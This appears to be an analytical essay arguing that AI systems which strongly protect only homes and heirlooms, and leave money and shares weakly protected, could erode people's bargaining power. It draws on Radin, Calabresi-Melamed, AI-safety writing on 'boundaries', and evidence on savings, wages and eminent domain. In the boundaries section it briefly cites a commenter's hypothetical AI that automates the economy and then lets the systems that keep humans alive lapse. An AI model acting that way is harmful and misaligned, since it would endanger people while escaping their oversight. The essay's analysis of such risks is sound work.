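# Fungible wealth as the basis of human bargaining power when AI systems can move property

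## What fungible property is and what weak protection means

Fungible property is property that people hold for what it will buy, so an equal sum of money fully replaces it. Cash is the clearest example, and listed shares, bonds and a landlord's rental flats are usually fungible too. Personal property here means things such as a home, an heirloom or a wedding ring, which money cannot replace. The American legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin (1982) argued in *Property and Personhood* that homes and heirlooms deserve stronger protection than cash and shares.

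That ranking makes sense if property law exists to spare people losses that money cannot repair, but it looks less safe once property is also a source of power. A worker with a year's savings can turn down a bad job and wait for a better one. This is leverage, the ability to get better terms by refusing, waiting or withholding something that others need, and much of it comes from property that nobody feels attached to. Suppose AI systems come to buy, sell, price and manage property on a large scale, and their developers build them to respect only the things that people are attached to. People could then keep their homes and heirlooms and live comfortably, but lose the means to bargain.

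### The jeweller's ring and the wearer's ring

Radin's own illustration is a wedding ring. If a thief takes the ring from a jeweller, the insurance money puts the jeweller back where she was. If a thief takes the same ring from a loving wearer, the price of a replacement does not, and perhaps no sum could. Her test is the pain of the loss: an object is personal property when replacing it would not relieve that pain. At the opposite pole stands money, which people almost always hold only to buy other things. (Lawyers ordinarily use "personal property" for movable goods, which is a different idea.)

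Since the ring is the same object in both cases, whether it is fungible must depend on the holder's relation to it. Radin's other examples of fungible property are the dealer's car, the developer's land and the commercial landlord's apartment. The tenant who lives in that apartment may well have a personal interest in it. Most holdings fall somewhere between fully personal and fully fungible.

Strong attachment to a thing is not enough to make it personal property, however. Radin wanted a standard firmer than individual preference, and she looked for it in moral consensus about which attachments help a person to develop and which do harm. A shoe fetishist's bond with his shoe fails that standard. So does the bond between a "caricature capitalist" and her empire, even if she cannot express her nature without controlling a vast quantity of things and other people. Radin thus deliberately classed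 wealth held for the sake of power as fungible.

Fungible property is still property. For Radin, refusing an object personal status only means treating it as fungible, and so denying the claims that rest on a preferred status. Her later critics show most clearly what that preference involves. Schnably (1993), in *Property and Pragmatism*, cites her rule: "The more closely connected with personhood, the stronger the entitlement." Under this rule, he says, a state might restrict a landlord's right to evict tenants who behave well, or require the owner of a shopping centre to let protesters demonstrate there. Clark (2005), in *Reconstructing the World Trade Center*, quotes her related claim that governments and courts may override fungible property rights in some cases where they may not override personal ones.

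The qualification "in some cases" matters because Radin did not regard savings or shares as free for the taking. Clark also quotes her saying that she did not deny all personhood interest in fungible property. She was writing for courts and governments about rent control, land regulation and the state's power to take land for public use. She did not apply her ranking to AI systems, and her article is not evidence for doing so.

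Some of Radin's critics think she gave fungible property too little protection because she underestimated how attached people are to it. Clark argues that a shopkeeper's business can be as much a part of its owner as a house, whereas Radin saw a strong case for treating corporate property as fungible. Clark also cites the legal scholar Jeanne Schroeder, who pointed out that people feel a loss of self when they lose control even of things they hold only as a means to an end. The worry about AI does not depend on this dispute, because it concerns what property allows its owner to refuse. That question applies even to an index fund that its owner feels no attachment to.

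### Three kinds of protection

The strength of a property protection can be described by what someone has to do to take the property. The standard terms come from *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972), which distinguishes two decisions that every legal system makes. The first is who holds an entitlement, such as whether one neighbour may make noise or the other may have silence. The second is how to protect that entitlement. The paper describes three forms of protection and illustrates them all with one house, owned by an imaginary man called Taney.

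- **Property rule.** Whoever wants the holding must buy it in a voluntary deal, at a price the holder accepts. If Marshall wants Taney's house he can keep raising his offer, and Taney can keep saying no.
- **Liability rule.** Someone may take the holding without consent by paying a price that a third party sets. A government does this when it takes Taney's house by eminent domain, the power to acquire private property for public use. Taney's complaint that he would have demanded more gets him nothing.
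- **Inalienability.** The law forbids a transfer even between a willing buyer and a willing seller. If Taney is drunk or incompetent, his agreement to sell the house does not count.

The same house falls under all three rules, depending on who wants it and in what circumstances. Calabresi and Melamed thought that most entitlements to most goods are mixed in this way, so asking how strongly the law protects a thing is a little misleading unless we also ask against whom. A share portfolio may be protected by a property rule against other investors but only by a liability rule against the state. The builder of an AI system that handles portfolios also has to choose which rule applies against that system, or inherit an existing one.

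Weak protection, then, means protection by a liability rule, or by a right that other interests can override. When other interests override the shopping centre owner's right, he keeps the building but loses some control over who uses it. Both forms are stronger than no protection. In an example from Calabresi and Melamed, Taney owns a cabbage patch and Marshall, who is bigger, wants a cabbage. Unless the state intervenes, Marshall simply takes it, whereas a liability rule would at least make him pay.

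Radin connected her ranking with this vocabulary. In a passage that Clark quotes, she wrote that one might expect the law to protect a family home against the government by a property rule and "not just a 'liability rule'", and she found it anomalous that American law gave homes no such explicit protection. Strong protection for fungible property also mostly means a property rule. Inalienability suits it badly, because money is of little use to an owner who cannot spend it.

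### Boundaries in AI safety

In AI safety, a boundary is a line around a person or group that an AI system should not cross without consent. The idea owes much to *«Boundaries», Part 1* by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), which describes a boundary as a kind of membrane, a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings physically or cognitively. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a digital firewall and a national border. Critch was partly interested in bargaining. Theories of bargaining usually start from each side's fallback, which is what it has if the two sides reach no agreement. For many people, that means a safe home to return to. Critch pointed out that a fallback is only worth something if the other side cannot damage it during the negotiation.

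Home is also Radin's leading case of personal property, so a system that protected homes would also protect people's fallbacks for a while. But people can stay at home and refuse an offer only as long as they have food and can cover rent and bills, and most people pay for these with money.

The safety researcher who writes as davidad took up boundaries for a proposed safety plan called the Open Agency Architecture. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024) is a written dialogue about their purpose. davidad wanted to state the injunctions against harming people and disrespecting their autonomy in formal terms that a machine could check. The most ambitious version would also include an injunction against excluding humans from cooperation. The boundaries belong mainly to humans, who can open them by consent, as when a patient lets a surgeon cut through the skin to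 remove a tumour. Lakin and davidad both accepted that boundaries would not cover all of safety, and that designers would have to specify some things separately, such as clean air and water.

Property comes up only in passing. Lakin's post *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* suggests that it may be possible to formalise and enforce the boundaries of physical property rights, but it doesn't mention bank balances or shares. In a comment on the dialogue with davidad, miyazono thought that property rights might be formalised as boundaries, but that these "vary wildly" with culture, local law and custom, so somebody has to choose among several candidates. miyazono saw an advantage in this, since developers could build systems to match whatever boundaries the law already protects. Title to a company's shares differs from Critch's clearest cases, such as a person's skin, because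 it depends on the jurisdiction.

The discussion under Lakin's post shows why the choice matters. Someone asked whether destroying all of a person's food sources, without touching the person's body, would violate a boundary. davidad answered that it almost surely would not, which is why he wanted to list sustenance as a separate goal. Another participant suggested that boundaries wide enough to include property rights would cover the case. The reply was that a person's food sources usually belong to a farmer. That seems right, and it is a problem for any rule that protects only a person's own belongings, because most people don't own a farm and instead have money to buy food from one. davidad also held that offering someone a bad trade they will foreseeably accept is not a violation, provided nobody has tampered with their judgement. He called persuasion a weak point of the boundaries concept.

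A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, an overview of this research, raised a harsher objection. The commenter imagined an AI that automates the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. Such an AI would have respected everyone's boundaries. A reply argued that if the AI had promised its support, breaking the promise would be theft. But a promise of future support is a holding with exchange value, much like a pension, so this defence works only if the boundary is extended to include something close to fungible property.

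### The argument, step by step

None of these writers proposes that AI systems should protect personal property strongly and everything else weakly. Radin was not writing about AI, and the participants in the boundaries discussion who mention property rights are inclined to include them. The argument is a warning about a design that a developer could reach by steps that each look reasonable. The developer could begin with bodies and homes, where the lines are fairly clear, put off financial claims because the law on them differs from place to place, and then find in Radin a respectable reason to leave those claims weakly protected.

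The argument runs as follows.

1. Wealth gives people and groups leverage, because it improves their fallback.
2. Most of the wealth that does this is fungible.
3. Weak protection lets fungible property change hands without its holder's real consent.
4. AI systems increase the number and the speed of such transfers.
5. The losses accumulate.
6. Therefore a rule that strongly protects only personal property is not enough to preserve people's leverage.

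The most obvious objection is that weak protection may not lead to loss. Money fully replaces fungible property by definition, so a holder who receives the full price of her shares is as rich as before. The argument needs a reason why takers would pay too little, or why the price would leave out something that mattered.

The premise about number and speed concerns AI-mediated transfers, meaning changes of ownership that an AI system proposes, negotiates, advises on, prices or carries out. Its best support is reasoning about incentives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies that keep strict human oversight will lose ground to those that hand decisions to AI, and that AI labour will probably be too fast, extensive and complex for people to supervise closely. It adds that financial markets might also come to move too quickly for human participants.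 These are forecasts about economic decisions in general, and they do not show that the resulting transfers would go against people's interests.

The conclusion also does not imply that every holding of money deserves a property rule against every taker. Taxation, for example, transfers fungible property without the individual taxpayer's consent, and nothing in the six steps makes it wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loss. *Relative disempowerment* is a fall in people's share of wealth and influence, even if their living standards rise. If human wealth doubled while total wealth grew tenfold, people's share would fall to a fifth of what it had been. Kulveit and colleagues warn that rapid growth could hide this decline because the usual economic measures would look excellent. *Absolute disempowerment* is a loss of resources so severe that people struggle to meet basic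 needs. They suggest this could happen if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or if human customers became such a small part of demand that markets stopped supplying goods people need. The six-step argument is mainly about relative disempowerment, although a group that has lost its leverage is less able to resist absolute disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues focus mainly on the displacement of human work rather than the taking of property. They note that about 60 per cent of American national output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and they expect that if AI does the work instead, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers. People might still share in the growth, they say, through government redistribution, a universal basic income or the ownership of capital. For most owners, that capital would be shares and similar claims, which sit at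 the end of Radin's continuum where protection is weakest.

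## How savings, shares and businesses give bargaining power

Two people can own property of the same value and have different bargaining power. Suppose two sisters inherit a million dollars each, one in cash and the other in shares that carry 30 per cent of the votes in a family company. The sister with the cash can leave her job tomorrow and live for years without another. The sister with the shares may not find a buyer this year, and if the company pays no dividend, the shares won't cover her rent. But the company's managers have to listen to her, because she can replace them if a few cousins vote with her.

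Wealth gives bargaining power in at least three ways. Savings let their owner wait for a better offer or refuse a bad one. Besides income, some assets give their owner control rights, such as votes, vetoes and the right to dismiss managers. Wealth also pays for collective action, such as strikes, lawsuits and political campaigns.

Collective action depends on cash. A strike fund, for example, pays union members while they refuse to work, so a whole workforce can hold out together even if few of its members have savings. A fund of $50 million that pays 10,000 strikers $500 a week lasts ten weeks, and an employer who knows the balance can work that out. Lawsuits and campaigns also need money long before they produce any result, and a richer opponent can often make them last longer. Acting together may itself strengthen workers. *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023), a theoretical model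 of wage-setting, assumes that labour will generally have more power under collective bargaining and attributes part of the resulting pay premium to that power.

The main assets compare roughly as follows.

| Asset | Waiting and refusing | Control rights | Collective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and bank deposits | Strong, because the owner can spend them at once | None | Strong |
| Listed shares | Good, unless the owner has to sell when prices are low | Votes, which count for little in a small holding | Good, after a sale |
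| Shares held through a fund | Much the same | Usually with the fund manager | Good, after a sale |
| A business the owner runs | Depends on its income, as a quick sale is difficult | Strong | Depends on its income |
| A home | Saves rent, but is hard to spend | None beyond the home itself | Weak, unless the owner borrows against it |

Everything in the table except the home would normally count as fungible for Radin.

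### The Nash bargaining formula

Economists often model a wage negotiation with a formula that the mathematician John Nash devised. Each side compares what it gets from a deal with its fallback, and the formula picks the deal that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

(worker's gain)^φ × (employer's gain)^(1 − φ)

The number φ lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the worker's bargaining power, meaning whatever helps her in the negotiation apart from her fallback. If both sides value every extra dollar equally, the resulting wage is

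w = φp + (1 − φ)Ω

where p is what the worker produces and Ω is the value of her fallback. A worker who produces 100, has a fallback worth 20 and has the same bargaining power as her employer (φ = ½) earns 60. If her fallback rises to 40, she earns 70.

A worker keeps her savings whether or not she takes a job, so they aren't part of her fallback. Let A be her savings, w her wage and b her income without the job. With the job she has A + w, and without it she has A + b, so her gain is w − b, which doesn't depend on A. If each extra dollar is worth as much to a worker as the last, a millionaire and a worker with an empty bank account get the same wage.

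Savings come back in once we allow for diminishing marginal utility, the tendency of an extra dollar to matter less to someone who already has many. A common way to represent this is to measure a person's utility by the logarithm of her wealth. Suppose that a worker and an employer divide 100, that both get nothing if they fail to agree, and that the employer values every dollar equally, as a large company roughly does. With equal bargaining power, the wage w is the one that maximises

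[ln(A + w) − ln(A)] × (100 − w)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition (100 − w)/(A + w) = ln((A + w)/A), which has to be solved numerically. Savings of 10 give a wage of about 34, savings of 100 give about 45, and savings of 1,000 give about 49. Even a wage of 34 more than quadruples the wealth of the worker with 10, so she needs the deal badly and accepts much less to avoid losing it. For the worker with 1,000, the wage adds only about 5 per cent to her wealth, so she bargains almost as if every dollar counted equally.

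In this example, no amount of savings raises the wage above 50, and most of the gain comes at low levels of savings. Increasing savings from 10 to 100 adds 11 to the wage, while increasing them from 100 to 1,000 adds only 4. Taking 90 from someone who has 100 therefore reduces bargaining power more than taking 900 from someone who has 1,000. Control rights follow a different pattern, since going from 49 to 51 per cent of a company's votes can matter more than acquiring the first 49 per cent.

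Savings can also change φ by making a worker more patient. The Nash formula gives the same answer as a game in which the two sides take turns making offers, once the delay between offers becomes very short. *Back to the Surplus* (2022), a model of growth and income distribution, uses this equivalence to interpret workers' bargaining power in terms of each side's discount rate. If the worker discounts future income at a rate r_W and the employer at r_E, the worker's share of the surplus tends to r_E/(r_W + r_E). A worker whose discount rate is three times her employer's therefore gets a quarter. Someone who needs money for Friday's rent discounts future income heavily, and savings let her discount it less. *Self-respecting worker in the precarious gig economy* (2019) also models the wage bargain as a waiting game in which the more patient side takes more, and mentions savings as one reason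 a worker might be able to hold out for a realistic offer.

### Savings and the search for work

These models predict that savings help, but not by how much. The most direct evidence concerns the reservation wage, the lowest pay at which a person would accept a job. *Individual Wealth, Reservation Wages, and Transitions into Employment* (Bloemen and Stancanelli, 2001) used a Dutch household survey from the late 1980s that asked unemployed people how many hours they expected to work and what monthly income they would need for those hours. The sample had 552 observations on heads of household and 474 on spouses, with a reservation wage for about half of each.

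Richer people held out for higher wages. Doubling financial assets from the average level went with a reservation wage, the lowest wage people said they would accept, that was 1.2 per cent higher for household heads and 7.7 per cent higher for spouses. Part of the gap arises because doubling meant about 4,000 guilders for heads and 17,000 for spouses. Even the 7.7 per cent difference is modest, and what people said they would accept may differ from what they later earned. Owning a mortgaged house made no significant difference to either group's reservation wage.

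People with more savings may also differ in skill or taste for risk, so economists have looked for cases in which similar people received different amounts of cash. Austria's severance rules created such a case until 2003. A private-sector worker laid off after 36 months or more in a job received two months' salary, while one laid off after 35 months received nothing. Card, Chetty and Weber (2007) compared workers on either side of the threshold. *Wealth, Portfolios, and Unemployment Duration* (Fontaine, Jensen and Vejlin, 2020) reports their finding that the payment cut the rate at which people left unemployment by about 10 per cent.

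Norway had a similar threshold at age 50. *Cash-on-Hand and the Duration of Job Search* (2012) found that a payment worth 1.2 months' earnings lowered the proportion of people back in work after a year by seven percentage points. The effect was smaller for people who already had wealth, which fits the worked example, where a given sum matters most to those with the least.

People with cash who stay out of work longer may be holding out for a better job, or they may be looking less hard. Bekhtiar and Winter-Ebmer (2026), in *Mitigating Mobility Frictions*, returned to the Austrian threshold with data on more than 500,000 job losses and measured how far away people's next jobs were. The payment raised geographical mobility by around 8 to 12 per cent, and the increase came mostly from low-wage and low-skilled workers, who otherwise move least. At least some people evidently used the money to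 reach jobs they could not otherwise have afforded to take.

Fontaine and his co-authors asked which kinds of wealth have this effect. They used Danish government registers for 1997 to 2011, with about 1.4 million spells of unemployment, and compared the same person across spells that began with different amounts of wealth. Total net wealth had no visible effect on whether people found work within a year, but people took longer to find work when they had more liquid assets (bank deposits, shares and bonds). The value of their property made no difference, and interest payments to banks sped up their return to work.

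This may be the most useful result in the literature for the argument about AI and property. The home has the best claim to strong protection on Radin's ranking, but it did not help unemployed Danes wait longer before taking a job. The assets that did help were ones she would classify as fungible. The study follows changes within one person's life, so it could easily miss the security that a lifelong owner gets from having no rent to pay. People with liquid savings waited longer, but Fontaine and colleagues found mixed results for the wages and length of the jobs they eventually took.

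Savings may do more for people who already have a job. In the preliminary draft *Wealth Inequality and Labor Mobility*, Pellegrini (2025) used an American household survey covering 1996 to 2006 to predict each worker's wage from the worker's characteristics and job. Workers who earned less than predicted had something to gain by moving, and she checked whether they did. Those with some liquid savings were 1.24 percentage points more likely to change jobs than those with none, and the gap reached 3.5 points at the bottom of the job ladder.

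Her explanation is that a new job is risky, because employers tend to dismiss recent recruits first and a worker without savings cannot afford a spell of unemployment. In Pellegrini's model, a typical worker with no liquid assets needs 24 per cent more pay to make up for that risk, whereas one with $2,000 to $3,000 needs only 10 per cent. The survey data fit this pattern. Workers without savings who switched jobs gained more than 30 per cent on average, presumably because they turned down smaller increases, while those with some savings gained about 20 per cent. Some unmeasured difference between savers and non-savers could still explain part of what she found, because her comparison does not come from a natural experiment like the Austrian threshold.

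### Austrian wages and unemployment benefits

The most serious evidence against the link between fallbacks and pay also comes from Austria. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (2020), Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues studied four reforms of unemployment benefits, in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001. Each reform raised benefits, in one case by as much as 28 per cent, for workers in some salary bands but not others. If a better fallback improves a worker's bargaining position, wages should have grown faster in the bands where benefits rose, even for workers who kept their jobs. Austria suits the test well because most people who leave a job receive benefits, including, after a four-week wait, those who resign.

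The Nash formula makes a definite prediction here. If φ is the worker's bargaining power and τ is the share of time she expects to spend without work after leaving her job, each extra dollar of benefit should raise her wage by

(1 − φ)τ / [1 − (1 − φ)(1 − τ)]

Jäger and colleagues set φ at about a tenth because studies of firms find that workers get about ten cents of each extra dollar they produce. They also set τ at about a tenth, so an extra dollar of benefit directly improves a worker's fallback by only about ten cents. But it also raises the wage she could demand from her next employer, and this feedback brings the predicted wage increase to $0.48. Allowing for people who don't claim benefits or whose benefits run out lowers the prediction to $0.24.

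Wages actually rose by less than one cent, and the data rule out an increase above three cents in the preferred analysis. Wages were just as unresponsive among low-paid workers, people likely to face long unemployment and people hired out of unemployment. The researchers also averaged the benefit changes across each firm to allow for bargaining by a whole workforce, and the response still fell far short of the prediction.

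This is strong evidence against the simple view that a better fallback directly raises pay. The study tested benefits, not savings, but a worker loses her benefit when she takes a job and keeps her savings, so a dollar of benefit should count for more than a dollar of savings in the Nash formula. If benefits hardly affect wages, savings should affect them even less through the same mechanism.

The finding does not rule out other kinds of leverage. In many disputes the real threat is to delay agreement rather than to leave for good, and Jäger and colleagues mention models based on this threat as one possible explanation of their result. A worker who holds out while keeping her job generally can't draw unemployment benefit, but she can live on savings, so savings might matter in such a dispute when benefits do not. This is an inference from theory that the Austrian reforms did not test.

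They also favour the explanation that workers bargain with competing job offers. If so, savings could raise pay by letting people look for those offers and risk accepting them, which is roughly what Pellegrini describes. The reforms also changed the benefits of people who already had a safety net, so they provide little evidence about people with no savings or benefits. They provide no evidence about the votes that come with shares or the money that funds lawsuits.

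In the US Federal Reserve paper *Household Debt, the Labor Share, and Earnings Inequality*, Robinson, Silos and Vilan (2025) argue that cheap credit weakened American workers' bargaining power. As interest rates fell from the early 1980s, households borrowed more. A household with debts runs out of money sooner when someone loses a job, so its members accept lower wages to get back to work. The researchers fitted a model of job search to American data for 2017 to 2019, then raised the monthly real interest rate from 0.18 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, its level in 1982. From the difference between the two cases, they estimate that falling interest rates reduced the labour share, the fraction of economic output that goes to workers, by 6 percentage points.

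The estimated effect of 6 points is about as large as the whole fall in the American labour share between 2000 and 2018, from 63 to roughly 57 per cent. If correct, it would mean that automation, globalisation and weaker unions explain little of the fall, although Robinson and colleagues claim only to have found one cause among several. Their supporting data show that people with credit card debt have shorter spells of unemployment, which agrees with the Danish result on interest payments. But the estimate depends on a worse fallback leading to substantially lower wages, and the Austrian reforms provide little evidence that it does.

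There is therefore much better evidence that liquid savings let people wait, move and change jobs than that they raise pay in a given job. The first premise of the argument holds in a narrower form. Savings give people the power to refuse, but in ordinary employment that power may get them little extra money.

### Labour's falling share of income

Most people's leverage has always come mainly from their work, which employers need and which they can withhold, rather than from property. Kulveit and colleagues' figure of about 60 per cent of American output going to labour describes the past century better than the present. The share was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in a November speech that the share stayed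 between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a newer official figure for pay and benefits as a percentage of gross domestic income, the total of all income earned in the country. On this measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. The earlier figure has a different denominator, so the gap between the two does not mean that labour lost three points in a single quarter.

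AI cannot have caused a decline that began in 2001, and it may not explain much of the recent decline either. Barr said in the same November speech that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers, the news agency IANS reported in *US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap* (2026). He added that who gains from AI would depend partly on workers' bargaining power and on whether it replaced people or made them more productive.

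Whether a falling labour share weakens workers depends on why it falls. If an employer simply makes a larger profit on each worker, he loses more from a strike than he used to. But workers lose bargaining power if the share falls because machines can do their work. In the earlier example, a worker and an employer divided 100. If an AI system can now do the same job for 20, the employer will pay a human no more than 20, so that is all they have to divide. A worker with savings of 10 now gets a wage of about 8.5, and one with savings of 1,000 gets about 10. The larger savings now add 1.5 to the wage, down from 15. If the AI system's price falls to almost nothing, savings will add almost nothing to the wage.

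As the value of people's work falls, property becomes a larger part of their leverage, but it loses one of its main uses, which is letting them hold out for a better job offer. Waiting puts pressure on the other side only if they lose something by it. An employer who needs a nurse loses money while she considers his offer, but a company that uses AI systems to do its work loses nothing while a former employee lives on her savings. The former employee can still use those savings to refuse a bad flat or put off buying a car. This gives her some leverage if the landlord or seller needs her business, but much less if they have plenty of richer customers.

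Control rights do not depend on the owner's ability to work. A shareholder's vote counts the same whether or not anyone would employ her, and money can still fund lawsuits and campaigns as long as courts and elections function. If labour loses most of its value, people will have to rely less on a few months' savings for leverage and more on voting shares, businesses and pooled funds. That would leave someone who now relies on a salary and a small bank balance worse off, because control usually requires large holdings or a great deal of coordination among small shareholders.

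The very rich might gain leverage at the same time. A rich person with an ambitious project now has to recruit scarce talented people, who can turn him down, quarrel with him or leave. If he could instead buy as many copies of a capable AI system as he could afford to run, he would face fewer refusals. Most people save out of their wages, so a fall in wages also makes it harder for them to acquire the property they would need to replace their lost leverage.

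### Who has this leverage now

Barr (2026) said in a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, that the bottom half of households in the United States held less than 3 per cent of wealth, the top tenth 59 per cent and the top thousandth 15 per cent. On these figures, the average household in the top thousandth has more than 2,500 times as much wealth as the average household in the bottom half.

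These totals include housing, which makes up much of what middle-income households own. The assets that matter most for bargaining power are scarcer than the totals suggest. Shares and business equity, which carry the control rights, are more concentrated among the richest households than wealth as a whole. Less wealthy people have little in liquid savings, particularly those who are out of work and need them most. By one common measure, 61 per cent of the people in Fontaine's Danish sample had no net liquid wealth. In the Dutch survey, the median unemployed household head had net financial assets of 998 guilders, less than the group's average monthly unemployment income, and a quarter owed at least 793 guilders more than they owned.

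Wealth also varies widely with age and income. In American survey data for 2019 cited by Robinson and colleagues, the median household had a net worth of $141,000, including housing. The median was $11,000 for the poorest fifth by income, $16,000 for households headed by someone aged 35 or under, and about $1.8 million for the top tenth by income.

Many people therefore have little of the bargaining power that protecting wealth is meant to preserve. If they lose their income, they rely on finding another job, help from relatives and whatever the state provides. Stronger protection for fungible property would change little for them unless some scheme also spread ownership. If Pellegrini's figures for savings of $2,000 to $3,000 are even roughly right, a little wealth would help them a great deal.

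Stronger protection of property could make things worse for people in debt. A loan is the lender's fungible property, and in the Danish data, interest payments seem to hurry borrowers back to work. If AI systems let nobody reduce a financial claim without its holder's consent, they would protect some people's savings, but also the debts that leave other people unable to wait.

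## Forced purchase at an official price

A liability rule takes away the owner's power to refuse and gives her money instead. The best-documented example is eminent domain, which Munch (1976) describes for the United States in *An Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain*. A legislature grants the power to a body such as a highway department, which chooses the parcels of land it wants. That body must first try to buy the land in the ordinary way. If the owner rejects its highest offer, it can go to court, which orders the sale and sets the price. The owner can dispute the price, but she can stop the sale only by proving that the buyer used its power unconstitutionally, fraudulently or abusively.

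The buyer also picks the valuation date, because courts award the market value on the day the buyer files its petition. By then the threat of condemnation may have lowered that value, since few tenants want a lease on a building that the city may soon take. The award excludes any special value the land has to its owner and any value the buyer's plans would add. Compensation is "what the owner has lost, not what the condemnor has gained", in a phrase from case law quoted in the Transportation Research Board's *Valuation Problems in Transportation-Related Takings in Eminent Domain* (2019).

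Like governments, many regulated companies have this power. The legal blog Inverse Condemnation reports that the US Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether a private pipeline company that takes land must also pay the owner's legal fees. An 1855 California statute went further. It let anyone who wanted to mine land that someone else had already improved occupy it after posting a bond, and three disinterested citizens set the amount. The state's Supreme Court read the statute narrowly and eventually struck it down, according to Smith's *Property and Property Rules* (2004).

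The mining statute is a closer parallel to the worry about AI than taking land for a motorway is. If developers build AI systems that may take fungible property whenever they pay the going price, those systems and whoever they buy for would have a standing power of forced purchase. They might have it without a legislature's approval or a court where owners could object.

### A business worth more than its market price

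Suppose a woman owns a printing business that an ordinary buyer would pay $1 million for. It is worth $1.3 million to her, because she knows the customers and has found a profitable line of work that nobody else has noticed. It is worth $1.9 million to a competitor, who could combine it with his own firm.

If he needs her consent, any price between 1.3 and 1.9 million leaves both of them better off, and splitting the gain equally gives a price of 1.6 million. If he can force the sale, he pays 1.0 million. The last column of the table shows a forced sale to a buyer who values the business at only 1.1 million.

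| $ million | Voluntary sale, buyer's value 1.9 | Forced sale, buyer's value 1.9 | Forced sale, buyer's value 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Owner's gain or loss | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Buyer's gain | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Total | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.2 |

The first buyer ends up with the business whether or not the sale is forced, and the total gain is the same. The forced sale only moves 0.6 million from the owner to the buyer.

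The market price of 1.0 million does not fully replace her business, even though its value to her is purely financial. She expected to earn enough from it that replacing it would take 1.3 million. If she valued the business at exactly the market price, the forced sale would leave her as rich as before. She would still lose the leverage that owning it gave her, because she could no longer ask for the 1.45 million she would have received from an equal split.

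The second buyer would never get her consent, because the business is worth less to him than to her. He takes it anyway, since he pays 1.0 million for something worth 1.1 million to him. The transfer destroys 0.2 million of value. She could prevent it by paying him not to take the business. He would accept anything above 0.1 million and she would pay anything up to 0.3 million, so an equal split costs her 0.2 million. Munch points out that such payments would stop every wasteful taking if bargaining cost nothing. But she would still have paid to keep her own business, and another buyer could make the same threat next month, which is the kind of extortion Smith warns of.

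The harm done by a forced sale depends heavily on the official price. Miceli and Segerson (1998), in *Takings*, give the example of the American Mill Acts, which let a mill owner flood his neighbours' land if he paid them 150 per cent of its market value. At 1.5 million, the printer would gain 0.2 million from a sale, and the second buyer would not force one. Several states have added fixed percentages to awards for land, according to Lee's *Just Undercompensation* (2013). However, a fixed percentage ignores differences in how much owners value their property. A bonus of 25 per cent would still leave the printer 0.05 million short, and would give a gain of 0.25 million to an owner who valued her business at the market price.

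### The veto, control and timing

The table does not include the owner's loss of the power to decide how others may use her property. DiCola argues in *Valuing Control* that this power has value apart from any money it brings in. An owner keeps it under a property rule, but a liability rule gives her only the money. DiCola's examples include a musician who doesn't want a politician to play his song at a rally. Most people feel less strongly about an index fund, but the same veto lets an owner refuse to sell to someone whose plans she opposes.

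The printer also loses her control rights, which let her decide whom to employ, which customers to serve and what to do with the profits. She can use the 1.0 million to buy another business that gives her similar control, but only if someone will sell her one.

She also loses the choice of when to sell. Smith compares an owner to someone who has bet on the future and is waiting for the result. If she is right about her new line of work, others will notice in a few years and the price will rise. A buyer with a power of forced purchase can demand a valuation today, before anyone else agrees with her.

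Most of these losses vanish for a small holder of listed shares, and here the objection about market value is strongest. Suppose someone owns 200 shares worth $50 each. The price is public, she probably values the shares much as other investors do, and she has one small vote among millions. If someone takes her shares at the current price, she can buy 200 identical ones the same afternoon, losing only the dealing costs and perhaps some tax. She had no bargaining power over the buyer before the sale either. Fennell's *Property Attachments* explains that ownership gives real leverage only if the owner can refuse to sell and the buyer has no good substitute. *Radical Markets*, a critical review from the Cato Institute, notes that shares and bonds have even closer substitutes than houses do.

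This reasoning fails when a buyer takes many small holdings at once. Suppose the company has 100 million shares and the buyer wants 51 million. Some holders will sell at $50, but others think the shares are worth more, and he may have to offer everyone $65 to get a majority. He would then pay $3.315 billion, compared with $2.55 billion in a forced purchase at $50. The forced purchase therefore costs the shareholders $765 million in total, including $3,000 for the woman with 200 shares. They can't all buy their shares back, because only 49 million are left and their attempts to buy would drive up the price. The buyer also has a majority of the votes.

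Munch describes the same pattern in land. A buyer of scattered plots can choose owners who are ready to sell, and pays about the market price. A buyer who needs adjoining plots must also deal with owners who would rather stay, so the price rises with each plot. The parallel is imperfect because a bidder for a company needs no particular share, so no single small holder can block the bid. But the holders can reject a bid together, and forced purchase removes that power.

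A forced purchase may also hurt people whose own property isn't taken. Fennell imagines five friends who live on the same street. One values his house at $400,000 with his friends there, but only $100,000 without them. A developer who forces the other four to sell pays him nothing for the $300,000 he has lost. Minority shareholders could be in a similar position if a new majority owner runs the company for his own benefit.

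### What governments pay for land

All this assumes that the official price at least equals the market price. Studies of eminent domain suggest that it often doesn't. Munch examined 773 parcels that Chicago acquired for three urban renewal projects between 1962 and 1970, and estimated each one's market value from private sales in similar parts of the city. Owners of cheap property generally received too little and owners of expensive property too much. A parcel worth about $7,000 brought about $5,000, one worth about $13,000 brought about its full value, and one worth about $40,000 might bring two or three times its value.

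She attributed this to the cost of going to court. Any case takes a lawyer some minimum number of hours, and the fee for those hours is large relative to the value of a cheap house. The city could spread its costs over several similar parcels and benefit from precedents it had already won. But it had to use its own legal staff, so the owner of a valuable building could hire better lawyers than the city's. If she was right, some leverage survives even under a liability rule, but mainly for owners who can afford to contest the price.

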